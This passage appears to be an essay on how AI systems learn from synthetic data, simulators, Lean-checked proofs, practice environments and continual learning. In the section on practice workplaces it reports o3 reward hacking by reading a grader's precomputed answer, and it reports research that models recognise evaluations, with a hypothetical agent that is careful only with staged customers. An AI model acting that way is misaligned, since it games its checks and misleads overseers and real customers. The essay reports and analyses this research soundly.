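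Finzi and colleagues therefore define a quantity that depends on the learner's computing time. Take all the programs P that can assign a probability to the data X within T steps, and find the one that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second is their time-bounded entropy. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any program can, but their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A million alternating zeros and ones also have almost no epiplexity, because a short program predicts them perfectly. Epiplexity is high only if a long program predicts the data much better than a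 short one, as with human writing.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up, over the course of training, how far a network's error is above its final level. A network whose error falls far and slowly has absorbed a lot of structure. Their more rigorous method usually gives estimates several times smaller, but ranks data sets in much the same order.

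One experiment compared three cellular automata of the same type as Rule 110. Each started from random rows of 64 cells and ran for 48 steps, and language models had to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the models soon learned to predict, so its epiplexity was low. Rule 30 produces output that looks random, and the models made no progress. With Rule 54, the models kept improving as they used more computation, and its epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and ran for the same number of steps, so program size is a poor guide to how much a learner can get from a program's output.

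The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games written in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is fairly easy, but working out the moves from the position is hard. The models learned more structure from the harder order, even though both versions contain the same information.

Epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is useful, as Finzi and colleagues acknowledge. Mastering Rule 54 teaches a model nothing about wet kerbs. But their work separates the consequences of what a generator was given from facts about the world that nobody gave it. A generator can supply only the consequences, though these can be valuable and take a great deal of computation to work out.

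### When models learn from models

A generator can also lose facts it was given. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when each model learns from text written by the one before it. They call the gradual decline that follows "model collapse". First the models forget rare cases, and later their output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original data.

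This can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly. Suppose that one in 1,000 messages to the delivery company is about a robot blocking a wheelchair. The first model learns this rate exactly and writes 1,000 messages for the second model to learn from. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of these is about a blocked wheelchair. The second model would then give such messages a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could recover them. Eventually, all but one kind of message disappears this way. Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar result for bell curves, whose spread shrinks to zero while their expected distance from the original grows without limit.

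They also took a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for every passage, trained the next model on the replacements, and repeated this for nine generations. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on the real articles had a perplexity of 34. Without any real text, later generations had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

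But developers don't normally throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, repeated the cycle with small language models and children's stories. Error rose with every generation when they replaced the earlier data with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to the earlier data.

They explain the difference with a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If every generation replaces the data, each one adds a full dose of random error. After 100 generations, the accumulated error is about 100 times that of a single generation. If the data accumulate, the i-th batch is only one part in i of the total, so it shifts the fit by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum

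1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. The extra data alone don't account for this. If each generation discards the old data but produces an ever larger new set, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, reaching about 5.2 times the single-generation level after 100 generations.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in this experiment. The experiment shows that a chain of models can stay close to a fixed original, whoever wrote it, but the models didn't have to learn anything about a changing world. Accumulating data also gave weaker protection for pictures of faces, where error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

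Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. According to *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), adding a small, fixed share of real data doesn't prevent it, but adding enough human data does. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as avoided if the error stays below some limit, but a model can meet that standard and still be worse than it would have been without synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which this happened.

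Filtering can help or do more damage. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) notes that a perfect filter, which kept only data true to the original distribution, could make the cycle stable. But it proves that selecting by narrow criteria removes variety. For example, a filter that prefers typical customer messages would remove the ones about wheelchairs even sooner than they would disappear by chance.

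### Rewriting human text

In the collapse experiments, models mostly write new text that imitates the old. Developers who want more training text often have a model rewrite existing documents instead, for example as a set of questions and answers. The facts in each document come from a person, and the model mainly changes the form.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models at Meta to compare web text rewritten by a model with "textbooks" newly written by a model. Models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same error on unseen human writing five to ten times faster than models trained only on web text, if there was plenty of data. Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. The textbooks may have done worse because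 they started from little more than keywords or outlines, so their facts had to come from the seven-billion-parameter model that wrote them.

The web text in that study was unfiltered, so part of the gain could have come from cleaning it. Niklaus and colleagues at Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts open models and data, used a harder comparison. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on the best collection of carefully selected web text gave an average of 13.8. A half-and-half mixture of good web text and documents rewritten as mathematics problems gave 15.3, and their best final mixture, with documents rewritten as tables, gave 17.2.

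Much of this improvement was on particular kinds of test. In one comparison, rewriting documents as tables and questions raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered the score on a test about everyday situations from 9.3 to 7.7. Questions and answers resemble the tests, so some of the gain may come from practice with their format, as Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge. Similarly, in *DataOrchestra* (2026), models trained only on rewritten text usually did better on knowledge tests but often did worse on tests of language understanding, perhaps because rewriting removes some of the variety of natural prose.

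Mixing in original text repairs some of this damage. With documents rewritten as tutorials, the Hugging Face models scored 12.3 when trained on rewritten text alone and 14.3 when half the text was original. Their scores were highest when 60 to 80 per cent of the text was synthetic, whereas Kang, Ardalani and colleagues found that about 30 per cent worked best. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one comes from test scores and the other from error in predicting human text. Synthetic text that resembles the tests should help more with test scores. The best share of synthetic text also depends on the model's size and the amount of real data available.

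Rewritten text can nevertheless improve the prediction of ordinary web text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens of web text, for as long as training helped. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each document reduced the model's error on unseen web text as much as 1.48 times the amount of real data would have. Joining each document's versions into one long text raised this figure to 1.64. Inserting model-written explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

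Kim and colleagues got better results when they joined the versions with the original last. They suspect that predicting a detailed original from simplified versions teaches a model more than the reverse, much as the harder order did with the chess games.

But Llama 3.1, the model that rewrote the documents, had eight billion parameters and had learned from far more text than the model in training, so some of the benefit may have come from knowledge it passed on. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) comes closer to ruling this out, because its synthetic text comes from a model trained on the same collection of documents. The best results still came from mixing synthetic and original text, with a synthetic share of about 12.5 per cent for a three-billion-parameter model and 25 per cent for a six-billion-parameter one. The data-processing inequality implies that the synthetic text can't have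 contained any new facts about the world. It must have helped by presenting what was already in the documents in a form that was easier to learn from than repeated copies.

On this evidence, synthetic text helps models learn considerably more from a limited supply of human writing, so Sutton is wrong that generating it is simply a mistake. He has a better case against replacing human writing with it, because models trained on a mixture of the two generally did better in these studies than models trained on synthetic text alone, and much of the synthetic text was reworked from human writing.

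### Proof checkers as exact simulators

A mathematical proof is correct if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and a computer can check this without any facts about motors or customers. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, works as a simulator in the same sense as a robot simulator. The state is what has been proved so far and what remains to be proved, and an action is the next step in the proof. Lean either rejects the step or computes exactly what remains. Here ρ̂ and ρ are the same function, because there is no mathematics outside the program in which the step would have different consequences.

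Sutton accepts this. He told Sequoia Capital that we know the operators in mathematics, and that Lean takes us from one state of a proof to the next. His objection that synthetic data are wrong therefore doesn't apply to proofs that Lean has checked. Like Rule 110, Lean shows that a little program can make a big world, since a small set of rules produces unlimited theorems, many of them extremely hard to prove.

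The best-documented example of training on such proofs is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how the company used a language model to translate about a million problems written by people into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof then trained by trying to prove or disprove these statements, and Lean checked every attempt. AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

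By autumn 2026, AI had gone far beyond school competitions. One of OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can't stay sharply focused for long. The proof covers every spatial dimension, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Mathematicians had previously proved only the two-dimensional case. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle in every direction. People had proved that conjecture only in up to three dimensions. The model produced the final proof on 18 October, and a Lean version passed the check the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*.

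No human text contained this proof, so the model can't have copied it. The proof follows from the axioms, so by the data-processing inequality it adds no information to them. Yet it was valuable enough that mathematicians had searched for it for 35 years.

The local smoothing proof was one of many successes. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to a model and published manuscripts on 372 groups of related results earlier that month. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing by the company's ChatGPT Pro system. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, reports that around 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three manuscripts, none of which came with Lean code, because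 of a sign error.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one somebody cared about. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from Xena reporting that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper concerns a conjecture from 1960 and the code proves only an intermediate result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the proof in the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution.

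For a system that trains on Lean proofs, a bad translation of a problem into Lean is an error in the task, not in the simulator. If someone asks for a proof about every triangle but the Lean statement covers only right-angled ones, the system gets its reward for correctly proving the narrower statement.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

These results would be the strongest evidence for machine-checked practice if OpenAI trained its models that way, but it has published very little about their training. In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated 21 September 2026, the company says it began training a new internal model on 28 August and that the model had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. It doesn't say how much of the model's practice used Lean.

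Earlier statements suggest that Lean may not have been central. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, its researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and long thinking times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). They said the model had received very little competition-specific training and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, but they gave no technical details. In 2026, a version of OpenAI's Astra model solved ten open problems. According to a company statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments first, people then used it to prepare manuscripts, and it translated each argument into Lean only after that.

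Much of the confidence in these proofs therefore certainly comes from Lean, but its role in training the models is unknown. The models could have learned from answers that a program checked against known solutions, from proofs that another model graded, or from Lean itself. In each case they would have practiced on tasks that could be checked in some way, though only Lean's check would be exact.

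Computer code falls between mathematics and everyday work. Running a program shows exactly what it does with a given input, but developers usually judge it by a limited set of tests. If a function is supposed to sort any list but is tested on only three, a program that stores the three answers will pass. Practice with such tests gives accurate but incomplete feedback, as KataGo's games against itself do.

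### Practice workplaces

Agents that do office work learn in environments built around working software. To train an agent to handle refunds, a delivery company's engineers might put copies of its order database and email program in an isolated software container. They give the agent a task, such as refunding a customer whose parcel arrived broken. When the agent has finished, a script checks whether the database contains one refund of the right amount. The engineers can then reset the environment and start again, and they can run thousands of copies at once.

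A simulated office has an advantage over a simulated street because the copy of the order database can run the same code as the original and respond to each command in exactly the same way. Everything around the software is harder to simulate. Real customers give vague answers, colleagues change their minds and websites get redesigned. Developers often have a language model play the customer, with the weaknesses already described.

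There is good evidence that practice on invented programming tasks transfers to real ones. In *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang, Lieret and colleagues automatically planted bugs in 128 real software projects and kept those that made existing tests fail, which produced about 50,000 tasks. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's successful repairs. The trained model fixed 40.2 per cent of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which people had reported in real projects. The bugs were artificial, but the surrounding code was real, so the model still learned from a great deal of human work.

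Some developers replace the software with a model. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), a language model predicts how a website would respond to each of the agent's actions. Agents that practised this way did more than 30 per cent better than the comparison methods on WebArena, a set of working websites that includes a shop and a forum. WebArena's sites are copies made for research, so the agents transferred what they learned from a simulated website to a working copy, and the live web could be harder.

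Agents also exploit flaws in these environments, as the virtual swimming creatures exploited errors in their simulated physics. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In one task, the model was supposed to write a faster program. Instead, it searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grading program had already calculated, and returned that. If such a run earns a reward during training, the agent learns to look for the grader's answer, which would not help it at a refund desk and might do harm.

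A language model may also recognise that a task is staged, a problem with no close counterpart in robotics. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The models were better at recognising tests when the transcript showed an agent using tools than when it showed an ordinary conversation.

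These rates come from asking models directly, so they don't show how often a model considers the question while it works. But even occasional recognition matters. Suppose every practice customer has an obviously invented name and every mistaken refund lowers the agent's reward. The agent could learn to check refunds carefully for customers with such names and be careless with real ones. More varied and realistic environments make this less likely, but developers can confirm that the agent checks real customers' refunds carefully only by observing it in real use.

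AI agents' results on real work have improved very quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance projects that people had been paid to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2. This is strong evidence that current training methods can prepare agents for real jobs. But the index doesn't isolate the effect of simulated practice, because newer models may also be larger, have learned from better human data, or have more time and better tools for each project. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train the same model with and without simulated practice and test both versions on the same projects.

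### Who chooses the tasks?

Javed's objection, that people have to decide which synthetic data are good, would stand even if all this practice worked perfectly.

The Hugging Face experiments both support and weaken his point. People wrote the instructions for rewriting, and the choice of instructions mattered more than the size of the model that followed them. But human judgement about quality was a poor guide. Qwen 3 perfectly followed the instructions for writing mathematics problems in a sample of 1,000 outputs, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. Models trained on SmolLM2's text nevertheless performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the same word, and Niklaus and colleagues think this monotony made them less useful. An expert reading individual examples would probably have chosen the worse data set, and the mistake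 would have been clear only after training. This supports Huang's answer to Javed that training results can show which data help.

A system can also generate and select its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a single language model invent small programming puzzles and then solve them. For example, it might write a program and an input and then have to predict the output, or receive the output and have to find an input that produces it. A Python interpreter ran the programs and checked the answers. The model's reward for inventing a puzzle was

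1 − (share of attempts that solved it)

or zero if every attempt failed. A puzzle that three attempts in four solve earns 0.25, and one that a single attempt in four solves earns 0.75. This pushes the model towards puzzles that are hard but possible at its present level, and it needs no person to sort them. Starting from a seven-billion-parameter model that had already learned to code from human data, the training raised the average score on outside tests of coding and mathematics by about ten points.

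Even with all the engineers away, the model could keep inventing programming puzzles and the interpreter could keep checking them. But people had chosen the types of puzzle and the rule for rewards, and the starting model had learned from human code. Similarly, OpenAI's mathematical model solved problems that mathematicians had already found interesting.

The method also relies on the interpreter judging every answer correctly. A refund agent could invent ten thousand complaints overnight, and a script could check that each refund matched the company's rules, but no script can check whether a real customer would have preferred a replacement. The agent would get steadily better at following the rules, while any mistake the engineers had made about what customers want would remain.

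## Must an agent go on learning after it is released?

If a refund agent's engineers misjudged what customers want, and its weights are fixed, it will repeat the mistake with every customer until somebody retrains it. Javed and Sutton consider this the central fault of today's AI. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can train a model as much as they like before release, and that he objects only to the learning stopping afterwards. His objection would still apply if the pre-release data were perfect, because a limited agent would still have to decide how to use its capacity where it is deployed.

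### Tracking in a world that stays the same

An agent may have to learn more when the world changes, but further learning can also help in a world that stays the same. For example, the robot that could remember only ten of its city's streets can gain from tracking, which means continually adjusting an approximate solution to suit the present situation instead of settling on one fixed solution.

Suppose the delivery robot can store only one number, its estimate of the chance that the next gate will be open. The gates never change, but its route takes it past 100 open gates, then 100 locked ones, then 100 open ones again. If an open gate counts as 1 and a locked gate as 0, the best fixed estimate is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 at every gate. A tracking robot instead moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards whatever it has just found:

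new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (observation − old estimate)

The number 0.1 is the step size. At the first open gate after a run of locked ones, the estimate is almost 0 and the squared error is almost 1. Each gate then shrinks the error to 0.9 of what it was, and the squared error to 0.81. Over the whole run, the squared errors add up to about

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

That is an average of 0.053 per gate, roughly a fifth of the fixed estimate's error.

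If open and locked gates alternate, the tracker does worse than the fixed estimate. Each observation moves its estimate away from the next one, so the estimate alternates between 0.474 and 0.526 and always misses by 0.526. Its mean squared error is 0.526², or about 0.277. Tracking with this rule therefore helps only if neighbouring moments are alike.

*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) made the same point with a task called the Black and White problem, which Koop describes in detail in *Investigating Experience* (2008). An agent wanders at random among twenty positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. It sometimes looks up to see the colour, which it must predict using a single stored number. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the colour it saw, and the best fixed prediction, one half, gives a loss of 0.69 per look.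 An agent that tracked, by continuing to update its number, had a loss of 0.10 when it looked up on 80 per cent of its steps, equivalent to giving the right colour a probability of about 90 per cent every time. When it looked up on only 20 per cent of its steps, its information was older and its loss was 0.45.

This comparison puts the fixed solution at a disadvantage because it has no memory of what the agent last saw. A fixed rule with one bit of memory, such as "the colour is probably the same as last time", should do about as well as the tracker. The experiment shows that an agent benefits from adapting to where it is, but not that it must change its weights to do so.

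Go is a more realistic test. In Koop's account of the Go experiment, two programs played on a 5×5 board. Both judged a position by adding up weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them fixed. The tracking program started each game with random weights. Before every move, it played 10,000 games against itself from the current position and adjusted its weights, so it learned what each pattern was worth in that game. For example, a black stone in the centre is usually valuable, but in one of Koop's positions Black can win only by playing near the corner.

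The tracking program won most of the 200 games in each match, with less than half the computing time for training:

| Largest pattern available | Games won by the tracking program |
|---|---|
| Single point | 62.5% |
| 2×2 square | 80.5% |
| 3×3 square | 86.5% |

The advantage grew as both programs gained more patterns, but it should have shrunk if limited capacity were the whole explanation. Koop calls this slightly surprising and suggests that richer patterns brought both programs close to perfect play, where a small adjustment to the current game is enough to win.

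The tracking program learned only from simulated games. These followed the exact rules, but the simulated opponent was a copy of the tracking program rather than the program it was actually playing. Sutton's own experiment in favour of learning during use is therefore also a case where simulated data worked very well.

### Choosing the step size

In the gate example, a robot with a step size of 1 would simply expect the next gate to be like the last. It would make one mistake per run, for an average error of 0.01. But if its camera sometimes mistook an open gate for a locked one, a large step size would make it overreact to each mistake. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, worked out the trade-off for a broad class of tracking problems. With independent errors and a correct starting estimate, the step size that minimises the paper's upper limit on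 total error is proportional to

(W / σ²T)^(1/3)

Here W is the total squared movement of the agent's target, σ² is the noise in its observations and T is the number of steps. Eight times as much movement doubles the step size, and eight times as much noise halves it. In the simplest case, and over a certain range of conditions, no method, even one that sees future observations, can do better by more than a constant factor. If the target never moves, W is zero and the agent should settle on a fixed answer.

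An agent usually doesn't know how much its surroundings will change, so Sutton wants it to learn the step size too. His 1992 algorithm, IDBD (incremental delta-bar-delta), compares the correction each new error requires with the agent's recent corrections. It enlarges the steps if the directions match, because the steps have been too small, and shrinks them if the directions are opposite, because they have been too large. In the Black and White problem, Koop started IDBD with step sizes from 0.1 to 10, and the step size always ended between 4.7 and 4.9, within the range that had worked best in her tests of fixed step sizes. (Steps larger than 1 are possible because the agent converts its stored number into a probability.) In a similar task where every colour was an independent coin toss, learning the step size helped only if the starting value was very bad.

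### Two memories for Go

An agent doesn't have to choose between general knowledge and tracking. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, proposed a design called Dyna-2 that keeps two sets of weights and adds their results:

value = permanent estimate + temporary correction

Their Go program learned its permanent weights from 100,000 earlier games of self-play. It learned its temporary weights from games simulated from the current position, and cleared them at the start of each new game. For example, the program learns in its permanent weights that an "empty triangle" of stones is generally a bad shape. In positions where the shape is good, it can learn the exception in its temporary weights without changing the general rule.

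Koop reports how Silver's Go program performed on a 9×9 board against the weakest setting of GnuGo, a standard Go program at the time. Silver's program won 5 per cent of games with permanent memory alone, 18 per cent with temporary memory alone, and 32 per cent with both. With ten times as many simulated games per move, the version with both memories won 57 per cent of games against GnuGo at full strength.

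Silver and colleagues also suggested training the permanent memory in a helicopter simulator, then letting the temporary memory adjust on a real helicopter. Their proposal is much more favourable to human-made simulators than Sutton's recent remarks, but it still addresses his concern that an approximation must suit the agent's present surroundings. However, the temporary memory keeps nothing from one game to the next. If the delivery robot used this design and cleared its corrections every evening, it would have to rediscover the same broken kerb every morning.

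### Why neural networks are bad at lifelong learning

A robot has to change its lasting weights to retain such discoveries, but neural networks that do this for a long time tend to develop two problems. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites weights that older knowledge depends on. Javed told Sequoia Capital that updating a large model from a single example damages what it has already learned. The other is loss of plasticity, in which a network no longer learns new things well after long training.

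In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, measured the loss of plasticity. They trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row. In each, it learned to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples. The tasks didn't get harder, so a steady fall in scores would mean that the network was losing its ability to learn. It got up to 88 per cent right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did at best slightly better than a far simpler linear network, and with some step sizes it did worse.

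In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk while the researchers changed the floor's friction every two million steps. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. It also failed when the friction never changed. The robot improved for about three million steps, but by 20 million it was failing in every episode, and most units in its network had become dormant. This can happen even in an unchanging world because a learner's own changing behaviour alters the data it gets.

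The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation (or continual backprop), adds one operation to ordinary training. The algorithm rates each unit's usefulness by a running average of

size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

The algorithm occasionally replaces the least useful unit with a new one. The new unit gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. Those zero weights also make it look useless at first, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

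With continual backprop, the network kept its plasticity through 5,000 picture tasks. When a network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time, ordinary training was eventually 5 per cent less accurate than retraining from scratch, and continual backprop removed the gap. The simulated ant kept improving for all 50 million steps when the friction was constant, although in this test the researchers also added a small penalty on large weights. That penalty is an old, simple technique, and it was enough by itself to preserve plasticity in the picture tasks.

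These results don't show that continual backprop prevents forgetting, because the network that learned 100 kinds of object kept training on the old kinds along with the new, and the picture tasks never returned to an earlier pair. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backprop generally failed to improve on its base method in simulated robot tasks, and concludes that stability was the bottleneck there. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) treats continual backprop as only one of several remedies, alongside replay, which mixes stored old data into new training.

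Sutton proposes to prevent forgetting by giving every weight its own learned step size. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights that ought to move. Small-scale evidence supports this idea. *TIDBD* (2018) extended IDBD to predictions of future reward and similar signals, and its learned step sizes beat ordinary methods on a prediction task with a real robot. But Javed doesn't think developers could add such algorithms to an existing language model. The model would have to learn how to learn while it acquired its knowledge, so developers would need to train a new one from scratch.

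At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said that his OaK design requires reliable continual learning and, according to The Tech, admitted that "we don't have it yet". In the later interview with Sequoia Capital, he called forgetting "totally curable" but expected combining the two remedies to take a couple of years. Nobody has yet shown that the two remedies work together in a large model.

### Adapting with fixed weights

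An agent can adapt a great deal without changing its weights, if it has learned in advance how to respond to what it observes. This is the main objection to the claim that it must go on learning.

When the delivery robot picks up a heavy parcel, the same motor force produces less acceleration, so the robot can estimate the load from its own recent movements. Ashish Kumar and colleagues used this idea in *RMA: Rapid Motor Adaptation for Legged Robots* (2021). They trained a walking policy in simulation with varied friction, loads and motor strength, and gave the policy a short summary of those hidden conditions. They trained a second network to estimate the summary from the last half second of the robot's movements and commands. With the weights of both networks fixed, a real four-legged robot adjusted within a fraction of a second to surfaces such as sand and mud that it hadn't met in simulation.

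Haozhi Qi and colleagues applied the method to a robot hand in 2022. They trained its policy only on simulated cylinders, but the hand could rotate dozens of real objects of different shapes and weights by sensing how they moved.

Language models do something similar with text. If a driver writes "the gate in Mill Lane is locked on Sundays" in a shared file, an assistant with fixed weights can use the note next week, even though nobody knew the fact when the model was trained. *Sensi* (2026) describes a game-playing agent that stores what it discovers in a database and puts it back into its context, the text the model can see, on every turn. The agent can keep learning over hundreds of turns without changing its weights.

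Javed replied to Sequoia Capital that context changes the model's state but not what it has learned. The model has already learned how to respond to different states, and new text only changes which one it is in. To show what he thinks is missing, he described people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

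His distinction is real, though less sharp than he makes it sound. The rule that updates the gate estimate is also fixed, and only the number it stores changes. Calling that number a weight or part of the robot's state doesn't affect how well it predicts. The important difference is in how many kinds of change the stored information can represent. The walking robot's summary can represent a heavier load, because loads varied in its simulator, but not a leg that bends the wrong way after an accident. A written note can record almost any fact, but reading about how to balance on ice doesn't give anyone the skill.

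Whether an agent needs new weights after release depends on how much of what it later encounters was covered in training. Hwangbo and colleagues' walking policies kept working through three months of wear without new weights. Lewandowski and colleagues' theorem about agents that stop learning doesn't apply to robots with ordinary rewards.

### Context against weight updates

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They gave a nine-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings: fixing one software project, writing programs for a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory and correcting queries to one database. The tasks in each setting arrived one by one, and only attempts made before the agent had any experience of a task counted towards its score. Any improvement therefore had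 to come from earlier tasks.

| What the agent changed as it went | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, by imitating its better-informed self | 27.1% |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Context, by keeping records of successful attempts | 49.4% |
| Both context and weights, by reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

Context alone helped far more than weight updates alone. Combining them scored highest, but by only 2.2 points over context alone, and each average has a standard error of at least one point. Updating the weights could also do harm. The imitation method trains the model to match the predictions it makes when it can also see a successful attempt or feedback on its failed one. This cut its success with the apps from 57.7 to 44.8 per cent.

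The test may favour learning in context, because each sequence had only 21 to 44 tasks and learning through weight updates is slow. In the longest sequence, the database setting, reinforcement learning did as well as context. An agent that serves the same company for years would have far more experience than its context can hold. But the test may also favour weight updates, which depend heavily on feedback. An automatic grader scored every attempt, whereas a refund agent seldom finds out whether a customer was satisfied.

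Mirtaheri and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons disagree. In one, which used deliberately difficult instructions, updating the weights worked better than relying on context. In another, improving the prompt could work better than reinforcement learning.

Test-time training, which updates a model's weights while it is working, makes the two harder to distinguish. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, let a subset of a language model's weights change as it processes text, so those weights act partly as a memory of what it has just read. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, applied test-time training to agents in the middle of long tasks and found that a stuck agent produces repetitive text, trains on it and can become more stuck. When they gave repeated phrases less influence on the training, the agent's success rate rose by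 up to five percentage points. The gains came mostly on tasks that the model could already do but tended to lose track of, so the updates seem to have preserved old abilities more than they taught new ones.

Companies can also update a model from many users at once. When Sonya Huang mentioned the coding tool Cursor, Javed accepted its autocomplete model as an example of continual learning. As he understood it, the company collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update from the whole batch. Updating on a large batch causes less forgetting than updating on a single example, but Javed finds the method inefficient. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what the model should learn. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) similarly distinguishes the personal way people learn from that of a chatbot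 whose makers retrain it every hour on the latest information from around the world.

Huang suggested keeping shared skills in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed agreed that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but insisted that the weights must also be able to change. For the delivery company, Huang's arrangement would already cover a lot. A pooled update could teach every robot to handle a new type of kerb, and a note in the context could record that one customer has a nervous dog. The arrangement would work less well if one robot had to learn a skill that no other robot needed.

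### Testing an agent that keeps changing

Freezing a model's weights has a practical advantage, as Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital. People check a language model's knowledge during training and then freeze it, which he said keeps the knowledge correct. If the weights keep changing, the knowledge has to be kept correct in some other way. Sutton wants to build a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent, but he presents this as a goal rather than something he can already do.

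The delivery company would need about 3,000 test trips without a dangerous incident to be 95 per cent confident that its robot causes such incidents on fewer than one trip in 1,000. If the robot later changes its weights, the company can't assume that the result still holds, because even a small update might have damaged a rarely used skill such as stopping for a wheelchair. If 500 robots each learn separately, there are 500 policies to test, and the same standard requires 1.5 million trips. Pooled updates are much easier to check, because all the robots share one policy and the company can test it before sending it out.

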